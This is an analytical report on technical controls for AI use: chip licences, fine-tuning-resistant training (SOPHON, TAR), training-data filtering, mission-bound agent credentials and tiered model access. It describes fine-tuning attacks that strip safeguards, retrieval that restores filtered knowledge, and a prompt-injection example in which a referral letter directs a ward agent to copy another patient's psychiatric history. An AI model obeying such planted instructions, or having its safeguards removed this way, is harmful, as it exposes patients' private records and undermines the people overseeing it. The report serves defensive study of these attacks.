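A hospital abroad may not want chips that need regular permission from Washington. The Chinese government has already denounced the three American chip bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If customers elsewhere share that distrust, they may buy from other suppliers, and the United States would lose both the sales and the control.

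Supporters expect security features to open markets. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to partner countries. Petrie also argues that licensing could let chip makers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Both predictions are more convincing for location checks than for licences. A buyer who can't get advanced chips any other way might accept a kill switch, but one with a choice of suppliers has little reason to. The June text lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much.

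### The hospital's five misuses

A chip licence does little against a thief who copies the discharge model, because the thief can run the copy on another licensed chip or on one that needs no licence. Encrypting the weights would be a much better defence, as long as the thief had no authorised chip and the developer never released an unencrypted copy. A licence is more useful against someone who steals the chips, because the chips would stop working once their allowance ran out.

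The hospital can rank its patients within its allowance, and a buyer can retrain the model using a small part of that allowance. FlexHEG could do more to stop the buyer if the guarantee processor ran only weights on a signed list. It could also screen the hospital's requests, but like any other filter, it would have difficulty detecting a ranking built from ordinary summaries.

A user who lies about a request never deals with the licensing system. The hospital could lie on its application, and the regulator would have to send an inspector to find out. Withdrawing the licence would be a strong penalty, but it would come after the misuse.

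The oversight body could make it harder for the developer to change the mission by releasing keys only for a particular version of the weights and a declared use. The developer would then need the body's approval before shipping a retrained version. But a new mission that used the same weights would need no new key, so the body would have to rely on the developer's promise or on a law.

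## Open-weight models trained to resist new uses

A chip licence works only on chips that check it. Anyone can run a model's published weights on chips that don't, so any restriction has to be in the weights themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules can't protect a model everyone already has, and that nobody can filter what people type into their own copies. A responsible-AI licence still applies as a legal promise, but it doesn't physically prevent a prohibited use.

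Suppose the developer publishes the discharge model so that any hospital can download it. The developer wants it to write good discharge summaries and to stay bad at other tasks, even after a stranger fine-tunes it. Researchers have tried training models to fail outside an approved domain, training them so that later fine-tuning fails, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

### Failing outside an approved domain

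Non-transferable learning trains a model to do well on one kind of data, the approved domain, and badly on another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Non-Transferable Learning* because requiring a key controls who can use a model but not what data they use it on. One of their examples is a company that wants its recommendation system to work for adults but not for teenagers.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the model's error as small as possible. Non-transferable learning minimises a quantity with two parts:

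L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A)

L_S is the error on the approved domain, and L_A is the error on the forbidden one. Because of the minus sign, training lowers L_S and raises L_A. The weight α sets how much L_A counts, and β caps its contribution. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 1.

If the approved error is 0.2 and the forbidden error is 4, L is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Raising the forbidden error to 10 lowers L to −0.8. Raising it to 50 has no further effect, because the second part has reached its cap. Without the cap, training could keep making the forbidden answers worse even if the approved ones also got worse.

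A network trained this way might process both kinds of data identically until its last layers and spoil the forbidden answers only there. Someone could then repair those layers with a few examples. The full method therefore multiplies L_A by a measure of how differently the network represents the two domains internally. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) describes later methods as variations on the two-part objective.

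The original experiments used small image networks. In one, an 11-layer network was trained to recognize digits on patterned backgrounds, with plain handwritten digits as the forbidden domain. After ordinary training, it correctly identified 91.3% of the approved digits and 97.0% of the forbidden ones. After non-transferable learning, it correctly identified 89.2% of the approved digits and 11.7% of the forbidden ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

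That version needs examples of the forbidden domain, but another needs only approved data. It uses an image generator to make altered copies of the approved images, which stand in for all other domains. In the same test, accuracy on plain digits fell to 14.7%, but results varied more in other tests. A network trained on computer-made digits still read 39.2% of plain digits correctly, down from 60.4%.

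### Making fine-tuning fail

Non-transferable learning fails when a buyer fine-tunes the model on forbidden data. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SOPHON* with an image model of 53.9 million weights. The model's approved task was to sort pictures into ten easy categories, and its forbidden task was to classify CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures. They fine-tuned each version on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, or 5,000 steps.

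| Protection | Approved task | Forbidden task before fine-tuning | Forbidden task after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 9.3% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 10.3% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% |

A model trained from scratch on the same forbidden data reached 62.7%, so a buyer would have done better to train a new model than to use the SOPHON one, which is the goal of the method.

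SOPHON includes the attack in the training objective. In simplified form, it minimises

μ · L_S(θ) − L_A(φ(θ))

Here θ is the model's weights, φ(θ) is the weights after fine-tuning, and μ is the importance of the approved task. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for up to 50 steps, recording its performance on the forbidden task along the way. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less, and trains the model normally on the approved task. This cycle runs 800 times with varying fine-tuning settings.

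The protection weakened when the attacker trained for longer. With different settings and 50 training passes instead of 20, accuracy on the forbidden task reached 78.8%. That was still lower than for an unprotected model but higher than for one trained from scratch, and the attack took roughly ten times the effort.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Its method, TAR, starts with a model in which a weaker safeguard has suppressed one dangerous subject. Over 750 rounds, TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each and adjusts the model's weights to make the attacks less effective. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's performance on harmless text and keeps its internal values on that text close to what they were.

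The model's resistance depended heavily on the exact training goal. When the goal was to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error spike for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. When the goal was instead to make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, the resistance lasted through the whole simulated attack.

They then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually for 500 steps. The forbidden questions test expert knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and guessing scores 25%. General knowledge here means the other subjects in the MMLU test.

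| Forbidden subject | General knowledge, without TAR | General knowledge, with TAR | Forbidden, without TAR | Forbidden, with TAR | Forbidden, with TAR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

With earlier safeguards, the biosecurity score climbed back above 60%, so this looked like a large advance. But suppressing a single subject lowered the model's general knowledge score by 8 to 13 percentage points. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less resistant to some kinds of fine-tuning not used in its training.

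### What independent tests found

Other researchers have found these defences less durable than the original papers suggested. Hong and colleagues re-tested five methods on a smaller image network and found that none fully resisted fine-tuning on forbidden data. Fine-tuning raised the SOPHON model's accuracy on the forbidden task from 24.8% to 72.9%, the highest of the five. An ordinary model scored 65.7% on that task without fine-tuning. SOPHON also reduced accuracy on the approved task from 88.2% to 69.5%. Deng and colleagues had suggested that larger models would balance the two competing goals better, so the small network may partly explain the weaker results.

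The same re-test found that fine-tuning on a small amount of approved data, without any forbidden data, raised forbidden accuracy to between 44% and 64%, depending on the method.

TAR has done no better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because it was delicate and took a lot of computing power. They also cite two earlier studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) re-tested TAR and SEAM, a newer defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both vulnerable.

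The defences are hard to rank because each team chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". It introduces a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, using nine kinds of tampering. Until developers routinely use tests like this, a claim that a model resists fine-tuning will mainly cover the attacks its developers thought of.

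### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The methods above try to suppress something the model has learned or could easily learn. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the learning by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data that excluded text about biological threats.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model then determines which of the rest to remove. This second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the open-weight model. A stricter version of the filter skips the second stage and removes every document the word list catches, about 8% to 9% of the total.

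Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right on a standard four-choice test of biothreat-related knowledge. On a harder version, which hid the other answer options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The team saw no loss of general knowledge outside biology.

To attack the models, the team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so the computing power needed wouldn't stop a determined buyer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get. The datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only a fairly harmless substitute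 for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering also held up under harmless fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the excluded material. This matters for ordinary customers because well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the Centre for Future Generations, warns. A hospital that fine-tuned the discharge model on its own letters might do so without noticing.

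The evidence comes from one subject and one size of model. The models were weaker than other open ones of their size, had no training as chat assistants and answered only test questions. Filtering also can't fix an existing model, since the developer has to train a new one. The team also added false information about biology to the filtered training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

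### How filtered knowledge comes back

A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers with the help of another AI model. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well.

Filtering removes facts from the training data but leaves the model able to use facts it reads later. A discharge model needs that ability to work with new facts in a patient's record, so a developer can't remove it without ruining the model. Someone could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine or a folder of documents and recover much of what the filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with that search tool could read the documents directly, so the model would add little. This argument is more convincing for a short abstract than for a thousand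 technical papers, which a model can read much faster than a person.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

The same weakness can be useful when a developer runs the model on its own server. The developer could keep the removed material in a separate library and let the model search it only for trusted users. A virologist would then get answers that a stranger wouldn't, even though both would be using the same weights. But this works only while the developer controls the server.

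### Why forbidding a subject is easier than permitting one mission

A developer can collect examples of a forbidden subject. The word list for the biothreat filter came from 24,453 documents, and TAR and SOPHON also train on samples of what they suppress. But a mission that permits only discharge summaries forbids every other use, and nobody can collect examples of them all. The source-only version of non-transferable learning uses altered images to try to solve this problem, but they covered only different styles of picture. A language model could be asked for poems, computer programs, insurance rankings and tasks nobody has thought of yet.

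The approved task also shares most of its skills with the forbidden ones. Writing a discharge summary and ranking patients by how much care they will need both require English, medical knowledge and the judgement to tell which facts matter. Even with images, preserving the approved use can conflict badly with blocking others. When Hong and colleagues applied the original method to DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and paintings, accuracy on the approved domain fell from 45.6% to 7.6%.

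Filtering has the same difficulty. If the developer filtered out everything except discharge summaries, the model would have too little text to learn to write well. Other research has found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge.

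TAR's results fit this explanation. It worked much less well when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests than when they used it to suppress knowledge of a subject. After fine-tuning, attacks on the model with protected refusals still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### The five misuses of a published model

Weight theft is a concern only when the developer keeps the weights private. If someone steals them, filtering the training data still helps, because the stolen copy is missing the same knowledge too. This protection doesn't depend on a key or approved chip that the thief could obtain.

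None of these methods prevents the hospital from using ordinary summaries to rank its patients. If the developer had foreseen the ranking, it could have tried to suppress that task. One version of SOPHON is intended to block a single way of classifying some data, such as guessing race from photographs of faces, while allowing other uses of the same data. But Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON only on image models.

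These methods are mainly meant to stop a buyer who retrains the model. Filtering makes it harder to teach the model a subject the developer left out, but it doesn't stop a buyer who wants the model to sort job applications. SOPHON and TAR offer some resistance to retraining on tasks the developer named in advance, if the buyer stops retraining early. Any of these safeguards does little good if the buyer can switch to an equally capable model without one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities.

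Filtering handles lying users better than the systems that check requests do, because the model lacks the filtered facts and can't supply them whatever reason the user gives. Honest researchers can't get those facts from it either, and lying works as well as before for requests on other subjects.

The developer can't change the mission of copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a new version, but hospitals can keep the old one, which protects them from the developer better than if the developer held the keys. The drawback is that the developer also can't correct a dangerous mistake in those copies.

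### Control after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government has far more power over a model that runs on its developer's servers, because there is nobody it can order to restrict access to a published one. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

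Advanced chips are a plausible chokepoint because a government can stop a hardware shipment more easily than a download. But Hedlin notes that while some open-weight models need specialised hardware, others run on a personal device. Chip controls could therefore slow foreign users of the largest models without affecting those who use a small model to write discharge summaries.

American rules on publishing weights would also miss many important models, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

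In the United States, requiring a licence to publish model weights could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

CFG proposes that developers decide case by case before release, and open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. That would require testing what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers were running such tests rigorously. There was also no common standard, so one company could release a model as capable as one that another had withheld as too dangerous.

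## Tying an AI agent's permissions to an approved mission

An AI agent needs a credential that a hospital's computers accept before it can read patient records, even if the person running it has downloaded the model's weights. The hospital can therefore restrict the agent even if its weights contain no restrictions. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, proposes tying an agent's credentials to a task that a person has approved. OAuth is the most common system for letting one program use another on a person's behalf.

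### What OAuth leaves out

Apps use OAuth to request access to a user's data on another service, as when a calendar app asks to read the user's email. If the user agrees, an authorization server gives the app an access token, a short-lived credential that the app sends to the server holding the data. The token lists what the app may do, usually as short labels called scopes, such as "read records". The app may also get a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.

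OAuth scopes define what a program may access, but not for which task. If a physician asks an agent to draft discharge summaries for one ward and the agent gets the scope "read records", it could use the same token to rank every patient in the hospital. OAuth would not detect this, because the token is valid and every request is within its scope. The token would also keep working for a while after the physician canceled the task.

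An existing extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more precise permissions, such as a limit on the size of a payment, but it doesn't record the task or when the task ends. In an earlier note on the design, McGuinness explains that a token determines whether a request is allowed now, whereas a Mission is meant to determine whether the task should be running at all. McGuinness compares this to giving someone power of attorney.

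### From a stated task to a token

Suppose an agent is to draft discharge summaries for Ward 7 for 30 days. It may read that ward's records and save drafts, which a physician checks and sends. The hospital runs the authorization server and the records server. Under McGuinness's draft, the process would go like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a proposal, called a Mission Intent. It contains the goal, the systems the agent needs, an end date and any limits in plain words, such as "only patients on Ward 7". The proposal goes straight to the server and not through the user's browser, where someone could alter it.
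2. The server works out the exact permissions the task needs. Here there are two, reading records and writing drafts, and both are limited to Ward 7.
3. The server shows these permissions to an approver, who could be the physician or an administrator. Showing only the goal would break the rules, because the goal grants nothing by itself.
4. If the approver agrees, the server computes two hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, much as a measurement in the Weight Custody Manifest is calculated from software, and any change to the text changes it. One hash covers the stated task and the other covers the permissions.
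5. The server stores the Mission, a record of the task, the permissions, both hashes, the agent, the approver and the end date. After that, only the Mission's state can change, from active to revoked or expired.
6. The agent receives an access token that lists the permissions. The token also carries a "mission claim", made up of the Mission's identifier, the address of the server that approved it and the hash of the permissions. The records server can check all this without contacting the authorization server.
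7. When the token runs out, the agent asks for another. The authorization server refuses if someone has revoked the Mission or if the 30 days are over.

A new token can carry fewer permissions than the Mission but never more. For example, the agent could get a read-only token for records, but not a token without the ward limit. If it also needs access to Ward 8, someone has to approve a new Mission. The same rule applies when the agent passes work to another agent. The second agent can receive only permissions that the Mission marks as transferable, and it can't use the first agent's token, because each token works only with its holder's key.

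The physician, the approver or an administrator can revoke the Mission at any time, but tokens already issued keep working until they expire. Tokens last five minutes in McGuinness's example, so one issued at 10:00 would work until 10:05 even if the physician revoked the Mission at 10:01. The records server can prevent this by checking each request with the authorization server, but each check adds a network call.

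A Mission can also limit how many times the server issues tokens. McGuinness's example allows 200, which would cover 16 hours and 40 minutes of work if each token lasted five minutes. An agent working continuously for 30 days would need 8,640.

The basic protocol has no state for a finished task. If the agent writes its last summary on day 10, it can keep reading Ward 7's records until day 30 unless someone revokes the Mission. An optional companion document adds a way to mark a Mission as complete.

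### What the hashes prove

The server computes the second hash as

authority_hash = SHA-256(type, server, permissions)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The type marks the hashed text as a list of permissions, so nobody can pass it off as a task description. Including the server's address stops anyone from reusing the hash on another server. The hash of the task works the same way. An auditor with the stored Mission can recompute both hashes and will notice if someone changed the ward or the goal after approval.

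McGuinness acknowledges that neither hash proves that the approver understood the task or that the server displayed it accurately. A faulty approval screen could show "Ward 7" while the server recorded permission for the whole hospital, and the hashes would still match the record. A companion document adds a hash of what the server was supposed to display, but that doesn't prove what appeared on the screen.

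Two Missions with identical permissions from the same server have the same permissions hash, even if their tasks differ. For example, drafting summaries for family doctors and ranking patients for an insurer could both require reading Ward 7's records and writing documents. Only the task hash would differ, and the token doesn't include it. The records server would receive two Mission identifiers, but the tokens couldn't be used to identify which Mission was for ranking patients.

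The Mission Intent has an optional "purpose" field for display and audit. The server is not allowed to use it to grant, widen or block any permission.

### What the ward agent can and can't do

The ward agent's requests would turn out as follows, assuming that the records server understands the ward limit:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the record of a patient on Ward 7 | Allowed |
| Save a draft summary for that patient | Allowed |
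| Read the record of a patient on Ward 8 | The records server refuses, because the patient is outside the ward limit |
| Send a letter to a family doctor | The records server refuses, because the token lists no such action |
| Get a new token on day 31 | The authorization server refuses, because the Mission has expired |
| Read every record on Ward 7 and save a "draft" that ranks the patients by expected cost | Allowed |

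The last request is the hospital's misuse from the original example. The agent has permission to read the records and to write the document where it does. An employee can then open the draft and send it to the insurer.

Even the Ward 8 refusal depends on the records server. Many servers check only scopes, and a scope such as "read records" can't specify a ward. Such a server would accept the token and return Ward 8's records too. The draft requires a hospital that relies on the ward limit to use a server that can enforce it. A server that follows the draft but doesn't recognise the limit must refuse the request.

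The hospital also has to prevent the agent from using ordinary OAuth tokens to bypass the Mission. It can set the records server to reject any token without a mission claim.

### Why the first tier doesn't judge individual actions

McGuinness divides protection into two tiers. The first, which the draft defines, controls which tokens an agent can get. The second checks each important action when the agent attempts it. McGuinness considers the first tier enough for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, but calls it "necessary but not sufficient" for agents that take consequential actions on their own.

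In the first tier, the records server compares a request with the permissions in the token. Nothing checks whether the request makes sense for the task or whether the situation has changed since the approval. This keeps the system fast and lets the records server work when the authorization server is down, but the agent can do anything its permissions allow until the token expires.

McGuinness's main example, an agent that reconciles invoices, has the same weakness. The agent may post adjustments of up to $500 each, but the draft sets no limit on the total, so the agent could post a hundred adjustments of $499. An experimental companion document would add running totals.

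Hidden instructions can also cause an agent to misuse valid permissions. Suppose a referral letter in a Ward 7 record contains an instruction to copy a different patient's psychiatric history into the draft the agent is writing. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI system reads. The instruction can't expand the agent's permissions, because the server fixed them at approval. But the agent can already read both records and write the draft, and the draft standard has no way to permit reading and writing while forbidding that particular copy.

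McGuinness's *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* describes the second tier, in which the Mission becomes a required input to the decision on each consequential action. The system that holds the data still makes the final decision under its current policy. This tier is optional, but anyone who claims to enforce Missions at request time must implement it.

A second-tier check, much like the mediator Microsoft recommends, could limit the ward agent to one draft per discharge. It would still miss a ranking built from ordinary summaries, and to recognise a ranking inside a draft it would need something like the filters that judge requests by their content. McGuinness accepts that the second tier can limit data leaks by a hijacked agent but can't rule them out.

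### Turning a loosely worded task into exact permissions

Everything above assumes that the server derived the right permissions. McGuinness argues in an essay on what he calls mission shaping that deriving them is the hard part. His example is a chief financial officer who asks an agent to assemble the papers for a board meeting, reconcile the final numbers and call back before releasing anything externally. Someone has to decide which systems the agent may inspect, what it may change while reconciling, which steps must wait for the call, and what counts as an external release.

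In the ward example, "Ward 7's records" is also ambiguous. A patient may have spent a week in intensive care before moving to Ward 7. If the phrase means notes written on Ward 7, the agent can't see the most important week of the stay, and its summary will be dangerously incomplete. If it means all notes about patients now on Ward 7, the agent can read everything the hospital has ever recorded about them, including an old psychiatric admission. The physician who approves the Mission may not realise that the phrase can be read both ways.

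No shared vocabulary maps tasks to permissions, so every organisation has to invent its own. McGuinness expects these vocabularies to accumulate exceptions, as earlier systems of job roles and permissions did. The approver would also find it hard to catch mistakes. The financial officer approved a sentence, and can't easily tell whether the resulting permissions also cover personnel files. A careful person can review the first few task templates, but not hundreds of them, so the organisations that use the system most would be the least able to check it.

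Many systems that do this translation use a language model. The same sentence can then produce different permissions on different days, and anyone who can insert text into the model's input can influence the result. McGuinness suggests showing the model only the user's own message and treating its output as a proposal for someone to review.

The draft lets each server choose how to translate a mission into permissions. It recommends that the agent propose a concrete list of permissions, which the server then narrows according to its policy. A server that works this way must always produce the same permissions from the same proposal and policy version, so that an auditor can repeat the step. A server may also generate permissions from free text, but then it should record its inputs and disclose that the results can vary. Neither method guarantees that the permissions match what the person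 meant.

McGuinness's essay also proposes granting permissions in stages. The agent can only read at first, and the control system lets it write once the agent has found out what the task involves. The later draft is stricter and requires a new approval for any additional permission. This is safer, but someone has to be available whenever the agent discovers it needs another system. McGuinness adds in *Open-World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* that the translation gets harder when an agent encounters unfamiliar tools and organisations.

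The closest precedent in the essay is Internet Explorer, which in the late 1990s sorted websites into security zones with different privileges. Administrators kept adding sites to the "trusted" zone because that was easier than fixing whatever had stopped working. Modern browsers still classify sites, but they depend mainly on isolating each one so that a bad site can do little harm. McGuinness argues that agents similarly need narrow credentials and human approval before irreversible steps, to limit the damage when the translation is wrong. He says many current deployments skip the translation, give the agent broad access and rely on the prompt to restrain it.

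### AAuth's missions

A competing draft, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), handles missions very differently. Dick Hardt, who also edited the OAuth 2.0 standard published in 2012, proposes a new protocol for agents instead of another extension of OAuth. In AAuth, every agent has its own signing key, and a "person server" chosen by the user handles approvals on the user's behalf.

An AAuth mission is mostly a description in ordinary language. In an example from Hardt's July revision, an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of around $5,000, and to show an itinerary before booking. The user can ask the agent questions and change the text before approving it. The person server then stores the exact text and uses its hash as the mission's identifier.

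When the agent needs access to another service under the mission, it can explain why. The person server compares the request with the mission and with a log of the agent's earlier requests. The server can decide by itself, ask the user or pass the question to an AI system that applies an organisation's policy. Hardt defends this design by arguing that fixed rules can't settle whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip.

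| | McGuinness's draft | AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the mission | A stated task and a list of exact permissions | A description in ordinary language, with optional lists of tools and services |
| Who applies it | Any server that receives the token | The person server |
| Widening the task | Always needs a new approval | The person server may accept an update by itself |
| End of the task | Revocation or expiry | Also when the user accepts that the work is complete |

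AAuth could catch some misuse that exact permissions allow. If the ward agent requested access to an insurer's system, a person server could detect that the request had nothing to do with discharge summaries. But the server evaluates requests for access, not every later use of that access. Once the agent can read the ward's records, it can compile the ranking without making another request. The server's decision also depends partly on the agent's explanation, which may be false.

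An AAuth mission lists approved services and tools, but the agent isn't limited to those services, and the protocol doesn't enforce the tool list because no outside party can see what an agent does on its own machine. Hardt says the tokens for remote services are AAuth's only hard control. The lists make it easier to notice afterwards that an agent departed from what the user had agreed to.

### Standing and criticism

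Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and each expires after six months unless its author updates or replaces it. McGuinness submitted the first version of his as an individual on 6 July 2026, and it expires on 7 January 2027. Hardt's, also an individual draft, reached revision 11 on 25 September. Both authors want their drafts to become standards, but the IETF has endorsed neither.

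McGuinness's draft names no implementation, though AAuth's draft has a section for tracking them. McGuinness's draft does include example hashes that programmers can use to check their code, and it describes a minimal version without the optional parts. One of those parts, passing work between agents, depends on another unfinished draft by McGuinness.

Hardt's draft contains the most direct criticism of McGuinness's approach, though Hardt directs it at Rich Authorization Requests, the extension McGuinness builds on. That extension requires programs and servers to agree on the meaning of every type of permission. Hardt considers this workable within one service but "combinatorially explosive across arbitrary services". He points to UMA, an earlier system for sharing access across organisations, whose adoption stalled because the participants couldn't agree on what permissions meant.

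The ward limit supports the objection. McGuinness defines five limits with a shared meaning: a maximum amount, an earliest and a latest date of issue, a customer account and a recipient's internet domain. Wards aren't among them, so the hospital and the supplier of its records server would have to agree on a definition. If they didn't, a server that followed the draft would refuse the agent's requests, which would delay the hospital but not expose its patients' records. Agreement seems achievable within one hospital, but Hardt is probably right that it isn't across thousands of unrelated services.

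In *Mission-Bound OAuth*, McGuinness ends a four-part series by questioning whether missions belong in OAuth at all. He had earlier argued that AAuth looked like a better fresh start for agents but had no clear place for an approved task. He withdrew the second point in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, after Hardt made missions part of AAuth.

### Which of the five misuses it stops

A Mission keeps a stolen copy of a model away from the hospital's records, because the copy has no valid token, but it doesn't stop the thief from running the model. If the server has tied the token to the agent's own key, as the draft recommends, a thief who also steals the token can't use it. Otherwise, the thief gets at most the Mission's permissions until the token expires.

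The hospital can still rank its patients within the Ward 7 Mission. It can also approve another Mission for the ranking, because it runs the authorization server and chooses the approver. An outside auditor might find the second Mission in the stored records. The model's developer has no say in either case unless a contract gives it one.

A Mission doesn't stop a buyer from retraining the model, because it covers what an agent may access, not which weights it runs on. If the buyer connects the retrained model to the same agent account, the authorization server will issue the same tokens. AAuth allows but doesn't require an agent's credential to include evidence about its software, which a server could use to reject an altered agent.

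A user gains less by lying than under ordinary OAuth. Someone who gives the ward agent a false reason can't reach Ward 8, however convincing the reason is. But a user can also lie when proposing the Mission, and the draft allows the same person to propose and approve it. The Mission records only one approver, so a hospital that wants two people to sign off has to collect the second approval outside the protocol.

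The scheme is most useful against a developer who changes the mission. In the hospital's case, the approved permissions are stored on the hospital's server, so a software update from the developer can't add to them. The developer could still change what the agent does with its existing permissions, such as by making it add a cost estimate to every draft. Whoever runs the authorization server can change the Mission itself, so the developer would regain that power if the hospital rented the server from it.

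## One model with two sets of permitted uses: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

McGuinness's Missions limit which systems an AI agent can reach, but not what its model will write. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can limit that too, by filtering some customers' requests more strictly than others'. On 9 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which lets the company offer it to all users. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in those two fields, and customers have to apply for it.

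This is tiered access, in which what the model will do for a customer depends on who the customer is and what work they do. It is the closest thing in commercial use to a restriction by mission, because applicants declare their work and Anthropic adjusts the filters to match. But Anthropic enforces the restriction on its server, and no encryption ties the weights to the declaration.

Anthropic first split a model this way in June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Before that, it gave the Mythos models only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to defend important software. Anthropic said at the time that a wider release needed safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built.

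### What Fable's filters block

The main filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, a less capable model usually answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. CyberScoop described Opus 4.8's cyber abilities as impressive, though not unique.

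In July, Anthropic published the categories it trains the cybersecurity classifiers to recognise. Penetration testing, in the second row, means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
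| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request. Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier can't determine from a prompt. Fable therefore refuses both, and the tester has to apply for access.

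The filters also block many requests that are probably harmless. They allow only requests that look clearly safe, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin at first covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was because beneficial and harmful research can look alike, as when scientists grow a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine against it. At launch, a hospital that asked Fable to summarise a patient's stay for a viral infection might well have got its answer from the weaker model. After the August update, Fable handled everyday health questions and more clinical work itself, but it still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

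### Applying for Mythos

Cybersecurity workers apply through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. All three include Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
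| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

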